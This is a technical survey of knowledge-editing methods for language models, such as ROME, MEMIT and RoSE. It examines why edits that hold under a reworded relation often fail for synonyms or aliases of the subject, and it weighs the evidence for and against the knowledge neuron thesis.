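# Do knowledge edits in language models carry over to synonyms of the same fact?

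## What a knowledge edit is, and when two wordings state the same fact

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing a language model's answer about one fact while leaving its other answers unchanged. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for small repairs, most often changing a few of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Edits also serve as experiments, because if changing certain weights changes the model's answer about a fact, that is some evidence about how the model stores facts.

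The strength of the evidence depends partly on whether the edit still holds when the prompt is reworded. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They edited GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, to complete the prompt "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". The edit worked on that prompt, but the model still produced "dentist" when "toothache" was replaced with "tooth pain" or with "odontalgia", the medical term.

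If the edit changed a fact about who treats toothache, the answer for tooth pain should have changed too, since a toothache is a pain in a tooth. But if it changed only which word tends to follow "toothache" in a sentence like this one, the result is about what one would expect. Deciding between these readings takes more than one example, and we first need to be clear about what counts as the same fact and how experimenters score an edit.

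### Facts, edits and scores

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the step. It recalls facts in the same way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after which GPT models reliably predict "Seattle".

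Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). An edit keeps the subject $s$ and the relation $r$ and replaces the object $o$ with a new object $o^*$. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes edits that modify a fact the model already held from edits that inject a fact it lacked. The toothache edit modifies a fact the model already held, though it fits the triple format a little awkwardly, with "toothache" as subject and "dentist" as object.

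A triple has no wording of its own. Someone has to turn the subject and relation into a prompt, and many prompts will do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, build this into their definition of the task. Let $X_e$ be the set of all prompts that ask for relation $r$ of subject $s$, let $Y_e^*$ be all the ways of writing the new object, and let $f$ and $f^*$ be the model before and after the edit. A perfect edit then satisfies

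$$f^*(x) \in Y_e^* \ \text{ for every } x \in X_e, \qquad f^*(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for every other } x.$$

Wang and colleagues allow the prompts in $X_e$ to differ in syntax, morphology, genre or even language. By this definition, the "tooth pain" and "odontalgia" prompts belong to $X_e$, and an edit that misses them is incomplete. Experimenters can't test all of $X_e$, so they sample a small part of it.

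They summarise the results in three scores. Suppose an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Efficacy is the share of edits that work on the very prompt used for the edit: "The Louvre is in the city of" should now lead to "Rome". The paraphrase score applies the same standard to a reworded prompt, say "The Louvre is located in". Locality concerns answers that ought to stay put, so the Eiffel Tower should still be in Paris. (Other papers call these reliability, generality and specificity.)

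What counts as leading to "Rome" varies more than one might expect. Meng and colleagues released a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert, two paraphrase prompts for each and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. Under its main scores, the new object only has to be more probable than the old one:

$$P(\text{Rome}) > P(\text{Paris}).$$

A model can pass even when its most likely next word is not the new object, and GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on efficacy before any editing. On zsRE, an older question-answering set, Meng and colleagues used a stricter rule, which required the new object to be the most probable answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps the same three criteria but has the model write a continuation and checks whether the new object appears in it, instead of comparing probabilities.

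### Five kinds of rewording

"Paraphrase" covers several kinds of rewording, and an edit might carry over to some but not others. For example, a hypothetical edit might use the prompt "Jeff Bezos was born in" to change his birthplace from Albuquerque to New York.

| What changes | A reworded prompt | Answer if the edit holds |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | The birthplace of Jeff Bezos is | New York |
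| The subject, by a synonym or alias | Jeffrey Preston Bezos was born in | New York |
| The object | Jeff Bezos was born in the Big | Apple |
| The subject, by description | The founder of Amazon was born in | New York |
| The language | Jeff Bezos est né à | New York |

Ordinary benchmarks mostly test the first row. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, compared ten earlier benchmarks with their own. Most of the ten reword the prompt, but only RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, tests an alias of the subject, and none tests an alias of the object.

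In the RippleEdits alias test, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and the experimenter then asks for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. The benchmark also asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which describes Prince instead of naming him. Cohen and colleagues reasonably classify this as composition of facts, because the right answer requires a second fact, that Prince founded the label. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explicitly requires the new answer only if the model already has that second fact. A failure on a description is therefore hard to interpret, because the edit may apply only to the name "Prince", the model may not connect Prince with the label, or it may have both facts and fail to combine them.

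UniEdit adds tests for subject aliases and object aliases, but in its printed examples the edit already contains the alias. One edit begins "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics) is a specialized branch of", and the model is then tested on geotechnics. Passing this test is weaker evidence than if the edit had never mentioned the word. UniEdit is also only in English, so it doesn't test translations.

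Rewording the object of a fact can require rewording the relation too. Niu and colleagues edited a model to change the philosopher Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, then checked whether it would complete a sentence about him with "linguist". That is reasonable to expect of an edit, but "linguist" is not a synonym of "linguistics". The sentence has to change from one about a field to one about an occupation, so the test rewords both the relation and the object.

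The focus on relations comes from earlier tests of unedited models. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such models give the same answer to differently worded questions. Its test set, ParaRel, contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Each pattern has a blank for the subject, and the experimenter puts the same name into all the patterns being compared. For example, a consistent model should name the same network after "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". The most consistent model tested, a large version of Google's BERT, gave matching answers for 61.1% of such pairs. That figure is from an earlier generation of models, but later tests kept the design.

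Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel's patterns, so its paraphrases also keep the subject's name. ROME, their editing method and the one used in the toothache example, reached a paraphrase score of 96.4% on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL. This is good evidence that ROME's edits survive rewording of the relation, but it doesn't show whether they carry over to "tooth pain", because CounterFact never replaces the subject with a synonym.

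### Associations between words, and propositions

The dispute over knowledge edits is about whether they change token associations or propositions. A token association is a model's tendency to produce certain tokens after certain others. A proposition is the content of a sentence, which other sentences can express in different words. An edit that changes a proposition should still hold when an equivalent expression replaces the original, but there is no reason to expect this of an edit that changes only a token association.

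Philosophers call two expressions interchangeable *salva veritate* ("with truth preserved") if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence false. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) describes a closely related principle about meaning, substitutivity, under which replacing part of an expression with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. This principle has known exceptions.

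Replacing a string of words with a synonymous one can make a sentence ungrammatical. Hupkes and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Peter Geach, in which "Plato was bald" and "baldness was an attribute of Plato" mean the same. The first string also occurs in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", and replacing it there with the second produces nonsense. Generating synonym prompts by automatic replacement risks similar errors, and a model's failure on a garbled prompt doesn't show whether the edit worked.

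The other exception, which is more serious, concerns belief. Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star) are both the planet Venus, but a person can know both names without knowing that. If she believes that Hesperus is visible tonight but Phosphorus is not, then "she believes that Hesperus is visible" is true and "she believes that Phosphorus is visible" is false, although only the name has changed.

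Now suppose a friend tells her that Hesperus is covered in cloud. She will repeat this about Hesperus, but if asked about Phosphorus, she will say she doesn't know. Her new belief fails the substitution test, even though she has learned something about a planet and not merely to put the word "cloud" after the word "Hesperus". It fails because she doesn't know a separate fact, that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet.

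The same could be true of a language model. When an edit to "Prince" fails to show up under "Prince Roger Nelson", one explanation is that the edit attached to a word. Another is that the model never treated the two names as belonging to one person. The second explanation is more likely for aliases than for ordinary synonyms. Someone who understands both "toothache" and "tooth pain" will almost certainly see that they mean the same thing, but nothing in the name "Jack Back" shows that it belongs to the French DJ David Guetta.

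### Checking that the model links the two expressions

A fair synonym test therefore has to establish that the model already treats the two expressions as equivalent before the edit. Hupkes and colleagues could guarantee equivalence in the data because they trained their networks from scratch on an artificial language. Its sentences are instructions for manipulating strings of letters (reverse this, repeat that), and the correct output is the resulting string. They introduced pairs of words for the same operation. In one condition, both words in a pair occurred equally often and in comparable contexts, while in the other, one of the words occurred only in very short sequences. This let them study how much evidence a network needs before it handles two words alike. Nobody controls that evidence when a model is trained on ordinary text, so the experimenter has to check whether the model treats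 the two expressions as equivalent.

Language models often answer a question differently when its subject goes by another name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 unedited models questions in which only the subject's name changed. They used 15,888 pairs of a standard name and an alternative from Wikipedia's redirect pages. The open model Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ", but answered "actor" when he was named as Jack Back. Sometimes the model did better with the less standard name. It got the sport of the footballer José García Castro wrong but got it right for "Pepillo II". In a preliminary run with Pythia-12B on another question set, 23.7% of pairs gave inconsistent results. Changes of spelling or punctuation affected answers least, aliases and abbreviations affected them more, and initials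 such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Larger models tended to be more consistent within several families, but no model was perfectly consistent.

If the model's answers differ within that many pairs of names before any edit, a raw failure rate on aliases after editing will overstate how narrow the edits are. But Nishida and colleagues also found a link between names. Accuracy under a given name correlated with how often that name occurred in the training text, and the frequency of the person or thing under all its names often helped predict accuracy beyond this. Facts learned under one name seem to help somewhat with another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models store facts purely word by word.

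Translations need the same precaution. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested 2,619 factual queries across 17 languages in unedited models and found that consistency of answers across languages correlated strongly with how well the models aligned the names of people and things between languages. If a model does not recognise the subject's name in a language, testing the edit in that language does not fairly measure whether it carries over.

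*SUIT* (2025), a paper on a newer editing method, keeps only the CounterFact facts that the model got right before the edit, so that the scores measure changes to facts the model already had. Researchers could easily extend this filter to synonyms by asking the question under both names before the edit and keeping the pair only if the answers agree.

The toothache example passes that minimal check, since GPT-2 XL answered "dentist" to all three prompts before the edit. This makes it more informative than a failure on an obscure alias would be. But agreement on one answer is weak evidence that the model treats the expressions as equivalent, because it could have learned from separate texts that dentists go with toothache and with tooth pain, without linking the two. A stronger check would compare the expressions over many questions, or have the model complete a sentence such as "Odontalgia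 is another word for".

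## How an edit is tied to the words that name its subject

ROME, the method used in the toothache example, is a locate-then-edit method. Such methods identify the layers thought to hold a fact and change the weights there. The math is simple enough that we can calculate, before running any synonym test, how much of an edit should carry over to a prompt that names the subject differently. This depends mostly on one vector, which the model computes at the last token of the subject's name.

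### How ROME makes an edit

A GPT-style model is a stack of layers. It keeps a vector for every token, and each layer adds to that vector in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part processes each token's vector on its own. A token's vector therefore can't depend on the tokens after it.

To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues ran it three times on each of 1,000 facts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single vector to its value from the first run. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts contributed more at that token than attention did (6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues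 took this to mean that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

ROME therefore treats the feed-forward part of one middle layer as a store of keys and values. A first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the token's vector into a longer vector $k$, the key. A second matrix $W$ turns the key into the value $v = Wk$, which the model adds back to the token's vector. If all keys had length one and were perpendicular to each other, $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ would store every pair perfectly, because multiplying it by $k_j$ would give exactly $v_j$. Real keys overlap, so retrieval is approximate. ROME assumes that the trained $W$ already minimizes the total squared error.

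Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris. ROME generates 50 random token sequences, each 2 to 10 tokens long, puts each one in front of "Space Needle", and records the key at the last token of the name. It then averages these keys to get $k^*$, so that $k^*$ depends less on the text before the name. This calculation doesn't include the relation, so an edit to the Space Needle's architect would use the same $k^*$.

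Next ROME looks for a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". No weights change at this stage. ROME substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the layer's output at the end of the name and improves $z$ by gradient descent on

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

Here $p$ is the edit prompt, the $x_j$ are the random prefixes, and $p'$ is the prompt "Space Needle is a". The first term rewards a high probability for the new object. The second penalises changes in the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is.

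The last step writes the pair into $W$. The new matrix $W + \Delta$ has to return $v^*$ for $k^*$, and among all the changes that achieve this, ROME takes the one that least disturbs the outputs for ordinary keys. Let $C$ be the uncentred covariance of keys, which records how large each component of a key tends to be in ordinary text and which components tend to occur together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. The least disturbing change is

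$$\Delta = (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1}}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}.$$

This update is a column vector times a row vector, which is why the method is called "rank-one editing". It can shift the layer's output in only one direction, from the old value towards the new one, and the prompt affects only how far the output shifts.

### The share that another wording receives

Now give the edited layer a different key $k'$, from a prompt that calls the subject something else. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k'$ gives

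$$\Delta k' = a\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad a = \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k'}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}.$$

With $a = 1$ the new wording receives the whole edit. With $a = 0$ it receives none, and the layer returns what it returned before, so the model should give its old answer. ("Share" is slightly loose, since $a$ can be negative or greater than one.)

Two keys can look alike and still have a small $a$. Take an invented case in which keys have two components, a common one that is large in ordinary text and a rare one that is small:

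$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^* = (2,\,1), \qquad k' = (2,\,-0.5).$$

The cosine between the keys, which measures how closely their directions match, is 0.76. But $C^{-1}$ gives the common component a quarter of the weight of the rare one. The numerator of $a$ is therefore $\tfrac{2 \times 2}{4} + 1 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$ and the denominator is $\tfrac{2 \times 2}{4} + 1 \times 1 = 2$, so $a = 0.25$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, which weights both components equally, $a$ would be $3.5/5 = 0.7$.

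Ordinary keys have a large common component, so an edit that responded to it would disturb many other facts. ROME's weighting avoids this by making the edit respond mainly to what is unusual about the edited key. As a result, a synonym that shares the common component but differs in the rare one receives little of the edit.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same coefficient while studying how a long series of edits damages unrelated facts, for which $a$ should ideally be zero. The paper computes $a$ for pairs of subjects in several models. At layer 0, it was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it was 1.00 for that pair and for the pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

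Spelling seems to explain such pairs better than the close relation in content that Hu and colleagues suggest. Both Russian names end in "ovsky" and both product names end in ".1". In GPT-J the feed-forward part of a layer runs alongside attention instead of after it, so at layer 0 the key depends only on the last token, and names that end in the same token must have the same key. ROME edits middle layers, after many rounds of attention that can combine the last token with the rest of the name. Still, the case shows that a high $a$ can come from shared tokens without shared meaning.

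### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

ROME writes one fact into one layer. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts into several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds the vector $z$ that the subject's last token should have at the last of these layers for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest to spread the change evenly across them. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the token's current vector and $z$, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer because the edit changes the keys in the layers above.

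Within a layer, let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of $R$ the changes in output that they need. The update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \big(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[k k^\top].$$

The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much weight MEMIT gives to preserving old associations relative to storing new ones. MEMIT compromises between the two, whereas ROME forces the layer to return the new values exactly. With 10,000 edits to GPT-J from the zsRE question set, MEMIT's efficacy was 96.7% and its paraphrase score 89.7%, while ROME, applied one fact at a time, scored 21.0% and 19.6%.

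When a single fact is edited, the edited wording receives somewhat less than the full change, and another wording receives $a$ times what the edited wording receives. The factor $a$ is the same as before because $\lambda$ cancels. When many facts are edited at once, the change each wording receives depends on the other facts' keys as well as the subject's key.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly by projecting the update. According to *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026), it multiplies the update by a matrix $P$, built from the covariance, that keeps only the directions in which ordinary keys have almost no variance. The edit therefore barely changes the layer's output for ordinary keys. If nothing else weights the keys, the share becomes $k^{*\top} P k' / k^{*\top} P k^*$. In an extreme version of the invented case, the projection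 would keep only the rare component. The share would then be $-0.5$, and the edit would push the synonym away from the new answer. Real keys have thousands of components and the outcome need not be so bad, but a projection gives no general reason to expect better transfer to synonyms.

### When a partial shift changes the answer

The formula for $a$ describes one layer's output. Several nonlinear layers follow before the model picks a token, so the effect on the answer need not be proportional to the size of the shift.

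A rough model shows what is at stake. Suppose that the later layers respond in proportion, and measure each object's lead over the other in log-odds. Before the edit the old object leads by $g$ under both wordings. After the edit the new object leads by $h$ under the edited wording. Under the other wording its lead is then $-g + a(g + h)$, which is positive when

$$a > \frac{g}{g + h}.$$

If $g = 2$ and $h = 8$, any $a$ above 0.2 flips the answer, so the synonym in the invented case passes. If $g = h = 2$, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the same synonym fails. ROME's search for $v^*$ pushes the new object's probability close to one, which makes $h$ large and the threshold low.

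*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives a related threshold and measures what amounts to $a$ in layer 5 of LLaMA-2, using 100 subjects from CounterFact. Another language model supplied ten other ways of naming each subject. With these names, the share mostly fell below 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. ROME's edits still held for about 61% of the renamed subjects, so a fairly small share must often be enough.

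Yan and colleagues found that ROME's new value vectors $v^*$ are much longer than the ones they replace. A longer $v^*$ lets the edit carry over to a synonym with a small $a$, but also to an unrelated subject whose key happens to overlap with the edited subject's key.

Pass rates also hide partial losses. In Meng and colleagues' original tests on GPT-2 XL, nearly all the paraphrases passed, but the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of only 62.7 points with the paraphrases, compared with 97.9 points with the edit prompt.

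The later layers limit the formula in another way, because a model may build similar vectors for "toothache" and "tooth pain" only after the edited layer. Then $a$ would be low and the edit might fail on the synonym, even though the model treats the two expressions alike by the time it answers. The model may also hold a second record of the old fact, in other layers or under the other name, that the edit didn't change.

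### What to expect from each kind of rewording

"The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in" word the relation differently but share the same text up to the end of "Louvre". Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key at the end of "Louvre" is identical in the two prompts, and so is the share of the edit it receives. The only open question is whether the later layers use the new value in the same way after "is located in". An edit that made the model answer "Rome" whenever the Louvre came up would also succeed on the reworded prompt, so success there is weak evidence that the model has learned a fact.

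There is good evidence that many edits tie the new object to the subject, roughly regardless of the relation. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited Llama-3.1-8B and then asked about a different relation of the same subject. ROME's paraphrase score was 99.2%, but in 57.4% of cases the edited model ranked the new object above the correct answer to the other question. For MEMIT the figures were 99.4% and 72.9%. Before any edit, the model made this mistake 2.2% of the time. The result is not surprising, since the key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the relation.

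The outcome is less certain when the relation comes first, as in "The birthplace of Jeff Bezos is", because the words before the name can change the key. ROME's random prefixes are meant to allow for this, and an edit should usually still work after a short, ordinary lead-in.

When a prompt replaces the subject's name with a synonym, such as "tooth pain" for "toothache", the tokens differ and the key generally does too, so the synonym receives a share $a$ of the edit. The formula has no term for meaning, so meaning can affect $a$ only if the layers below the edit have already given the two names similar keys. Results should therefore vary from one pair of names to the next. When the edit fails to carry over, the model should give its old answer, as GPT-2 XL did when it kept answering "dentist", because the layer's old output is still present when $a$ is small.

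When a prompt replaces the object, as in "Jeff Bezos was born in the Big", the subject's key is unchanged and the prompt receives the same share of the edit as the original. The result then depends on whether $v^*$ favours "Apple" as well as "New York". ROME's search rewards only the tokens of the new object as written in the edit request, but the vector it finds may also favour related words, because the model converts that vector into an answer using its existing associations. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither phrase contains the word "medicine". This is a single printed example, but it shows that an edit's effects can go beyond the target token.

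A prompt can describe the subject without naming it, as "The founder of Amazon was born in" does with Jeff Bezos. The key at the end of "Amazon" is a key for Amazon, or perhaps for "founder of Amazon", and there is little reason to expect it to resemble the key for "Jeff Bezos" that ROME edited. Reversed prompts have the same problem. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

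A model that reasons in writing can get around this. If it first writes that the founder of Amazon is Jeff Bezos, the name is now in the text, and its key can bring out the edited value. Ye and colleagues saw something similar in chat-style questions that combined an edited fact with a second one. A ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B worked step by step through 81.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But the questions named the edited subject, so they don't test descriptions directly.

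The French prompt "Jeff Bezos est né à" begins with the same name in the same letters, so it should produce the same key as the English prompt. A French translation can therefore be an easier test of the key than an English synonym. A language that writes the name in another script is a harder test, because all the tokens change.

### The covariance trap

If $C^{-1}$ can make the share small even when keys are similar, the obvious remedy is to leave it out. Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed this for the special case where one edit changes several facts about the same subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. MEMIT handles this case badly because all the facts share a key, and a matrix can return only one value for each key. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, named this problem key collision and showed that efficacy falls as the keys in a batch of edits get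 closer together. Their method, also called MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that makes the model produce all the new facts.

Liu and colleagues found that facts edited with MEMIT-Merge often hold when the model completes the original sentence but fail when a user asks about them in a question with instructions. To explain this, they compare an edit's deviation $D$ with its tolerance $R$, and expect the edit to carry over only if $D \le R$. $D$ is the distance between what the edit adds under the original wording and what it adds under the new wording. $R$ is how much random noise can be added to $v^*$ before the model stops reliably giving the new answer.

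| Average length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| $R$, one fact edited | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| $R$, several facts about one subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| $D$, using $C$ | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| $D$, using the identity matrix | 17.4 | 2.2 |

With one fact, the tolerance is so large that the deviation hardly matters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the edited model tends to produce the new object whenever the subject comes up. With several facts, the tolerance is much smaller because one value has to work for all of them, and the deviation exceeds it. Yet the keys differ little between phrasings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the keys for a statement, a question and an instruction about the same fact was between 0.88 and 0.92. Liu and colleagues conclude that $C^{-1}$ magnifies this small difference into a large one, which they call the covariance trap.

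Their method, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix. It also searches for $v^*$ using eight wordings of each relation instead of one, to raise the tolerance. On questions with instructions, edits to Qwen2.5-7B had an efficacy of 86.7% with RoSE, compared with 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge, and a paraphrase score of 63.8%, compared with 52.8%. Locality was nearly the same (63.3% with RoSE and 63.8% with MEMIT-Merge). Removing either component lowered both efficacy and the paraphrase score.

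The measurements agree with the formula for $a$. For a single edit, $D$ is the part of the shift that the new wording misses, which equals $|1 - a|$ times the shift that the original wording receives. In the invented example, dropping $C$ cuts the missing part from 0.75 to 0.3. The measured fall in Qwen2.5-7B, from 26.1 to 17.4, is in the same direction, though some of it could come from a change in the size of the whole shift.

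The mathematical argument for the trap is another matter. Write $\delta = k' - k^*$ for the difference between the keys. Then

$$a = 1 + \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} \delta}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}.$$

Liu and colleagues estimate $D$ by the length of $C^{-1}\delta$, which can be large. But the edit responds only to the part of $C^{-1}\delta$ that lies along $k^*$, and they derive their estimate by assuming that this part is about zero. If it were, $a$ would be 1 and there would be no deviation.

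The invented case suggests a better explanation. In that case, $C^{-1}$ doesn't stretch $\delta = (0, -1.5)$. The share falls because $C^{-1}$ discounts the common component, on which the two wordings agree. When wordings differ in the common component instead, the covariance raises the share. For $k' = (1, 1)$, the share is 0.75 with $C$ and 0.6 without it. So $C$ doesn't always lower the share, though it seems to have done so on average for the rewordings that Liu and colleagues tried.

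The comparison of $D$ with $R$ is also rough, because $R$ comes from noise in random directions, most of which have little to do with either answer. The deviation in a single edit points back towards the old value, where the same distance should do more harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the identity matrix alone leaves $D$ at 2.2, above the tolerance of 1.7, so by the paper's own criterion the better search for $v^*$ is also needed.

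Dropping $C$ does little harm to locality because the keys of different subjects are usually close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.04 in one comparison. Similar subjects can have much closer keys. Those for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of around 0.5, and with both RoSE and MEMIT-Merge, an edit that made the model name Elon Musk as the one who released the iPhone 16 also made it name him for the iPhone 11. This is a problem for any attempt to reach synonyms by making edits respond to more distant keys. An alias and a rival product can be equally far from the edited name, so an edit that reaches the alias would also change the rival product.

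RoSE's own tests don't show how well it would work on synonyms. The test questions keep the subject's name or use something very close to it ("Apple" may become "Apple Inc."). A pair such as "toothache" and "odontalgia" could easily have keys much further apart than 0.88.

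## The view that edits change associations between words

Niu and colleagues, who ran the toothache experiment, argue that ROME changes associations between particular tokens, and that the feed-forward layers it edits don't store knowledge. They say these layers hold "token expression patterns", which are regularities in how words occur together. A person can often describe such a pattern in terms of meaning or grammar, but it doesn't correspond neatly to any fact or rule.

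They criticize the knowledge neuron thesis, the view that a model recalls a fact by looking it up in its feed-forward weights. The success of edits like ROME's is one of the main arguments for the thesis, so if those edits change much less than a whole fact, the thesis loses support.

### The knowledge neuron thesis

Researchers call each component of a feed-forward layer's key vector a neuron. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, which fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its usual value $\bar w$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

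$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

As defined, this equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the fall in probability when that one neuron is set to zero.

A neuron might score highly because of a prompt's grammar or an incidental word, so Dai and colleagues compared several prompts for each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the cut-off for each relation to keep two to five neurons on average, and ended up with about four per fact.

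Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. In a test on web text, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less to a sentence calling Dublin the most iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences name Dublin and Ireland, so the neurons respond to more than the two names occurring together, though only the first sentence contains the word "capital".

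Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts. They changed the weights that determine each neuron's contribution to the layer's output, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. This made the new answer BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons never did.

The thesis assumes that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by searching for a fact's neurons separately under each wording, then calculating what share of those neurons turned up under more than one. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts fell below the cut-off for consistency under all three search methods, and for those facts the average share was about 3%. Erasing the neurons for one wording of such a fact scored 34% on that wording and 4% on the others. Erasing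 the neurons for every wording raised the 4% to 40%, but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

The rewordings can be as slight as "has the position of" and "holds the position of". This seems to conflict with ROME's high paraphrase scores, but Dai and colleagues examine neurons at the blank, where the model has already processed the relation, while ROME edits at the end of the subject's name, usually before the model reaches the relation. So these results count against knowledge neurons but are weak evidence about ROME.

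### Neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs from it in a single feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made words such as "two" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used them.

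The search localised the grammatical agreement between "those" and "horses" about as sharply as it localises facts, and in the same upper layers. Niu and colleagues infer that facts and grammar may depend on one mechanism, and that finding neurons for a fact is not evidence that the model has a special store for facts.

Niu and colleagues also doubt that the number neurons hold knowledge of grammar. Setting the plural neuron to zero made "scattered" less likely too. "Scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to reflect how often words occur together as well as grammar. The effect was also small, changing the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. In tests they cite, factual edits to knowledge neurons worked only 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

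Feed-forward layers may store facts even if a few of their neurons have only weak effects. ParaRel alone contains 27,738 facts. At four neurons per fact, storing them separately would take about three times as many neurons as BERT's feed-forward layers have, so many neurons must help store several facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives this kind of sharing as a reason to study features, which combine many neurons, and finds that features affect a model's answers more than single neurons do.

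The inference to a common mechanism also has a gap, because one layer could hold both facts and grammatical patterns, and the search might favour neurons that influence predictions of every kind. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found signs of such a bias when repeating the search in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where eight neurons came up for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts. Setting each prompt's twenty highest-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, although one would expect it to fall if those neurons stored the answer. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions the model has already mostly formed.

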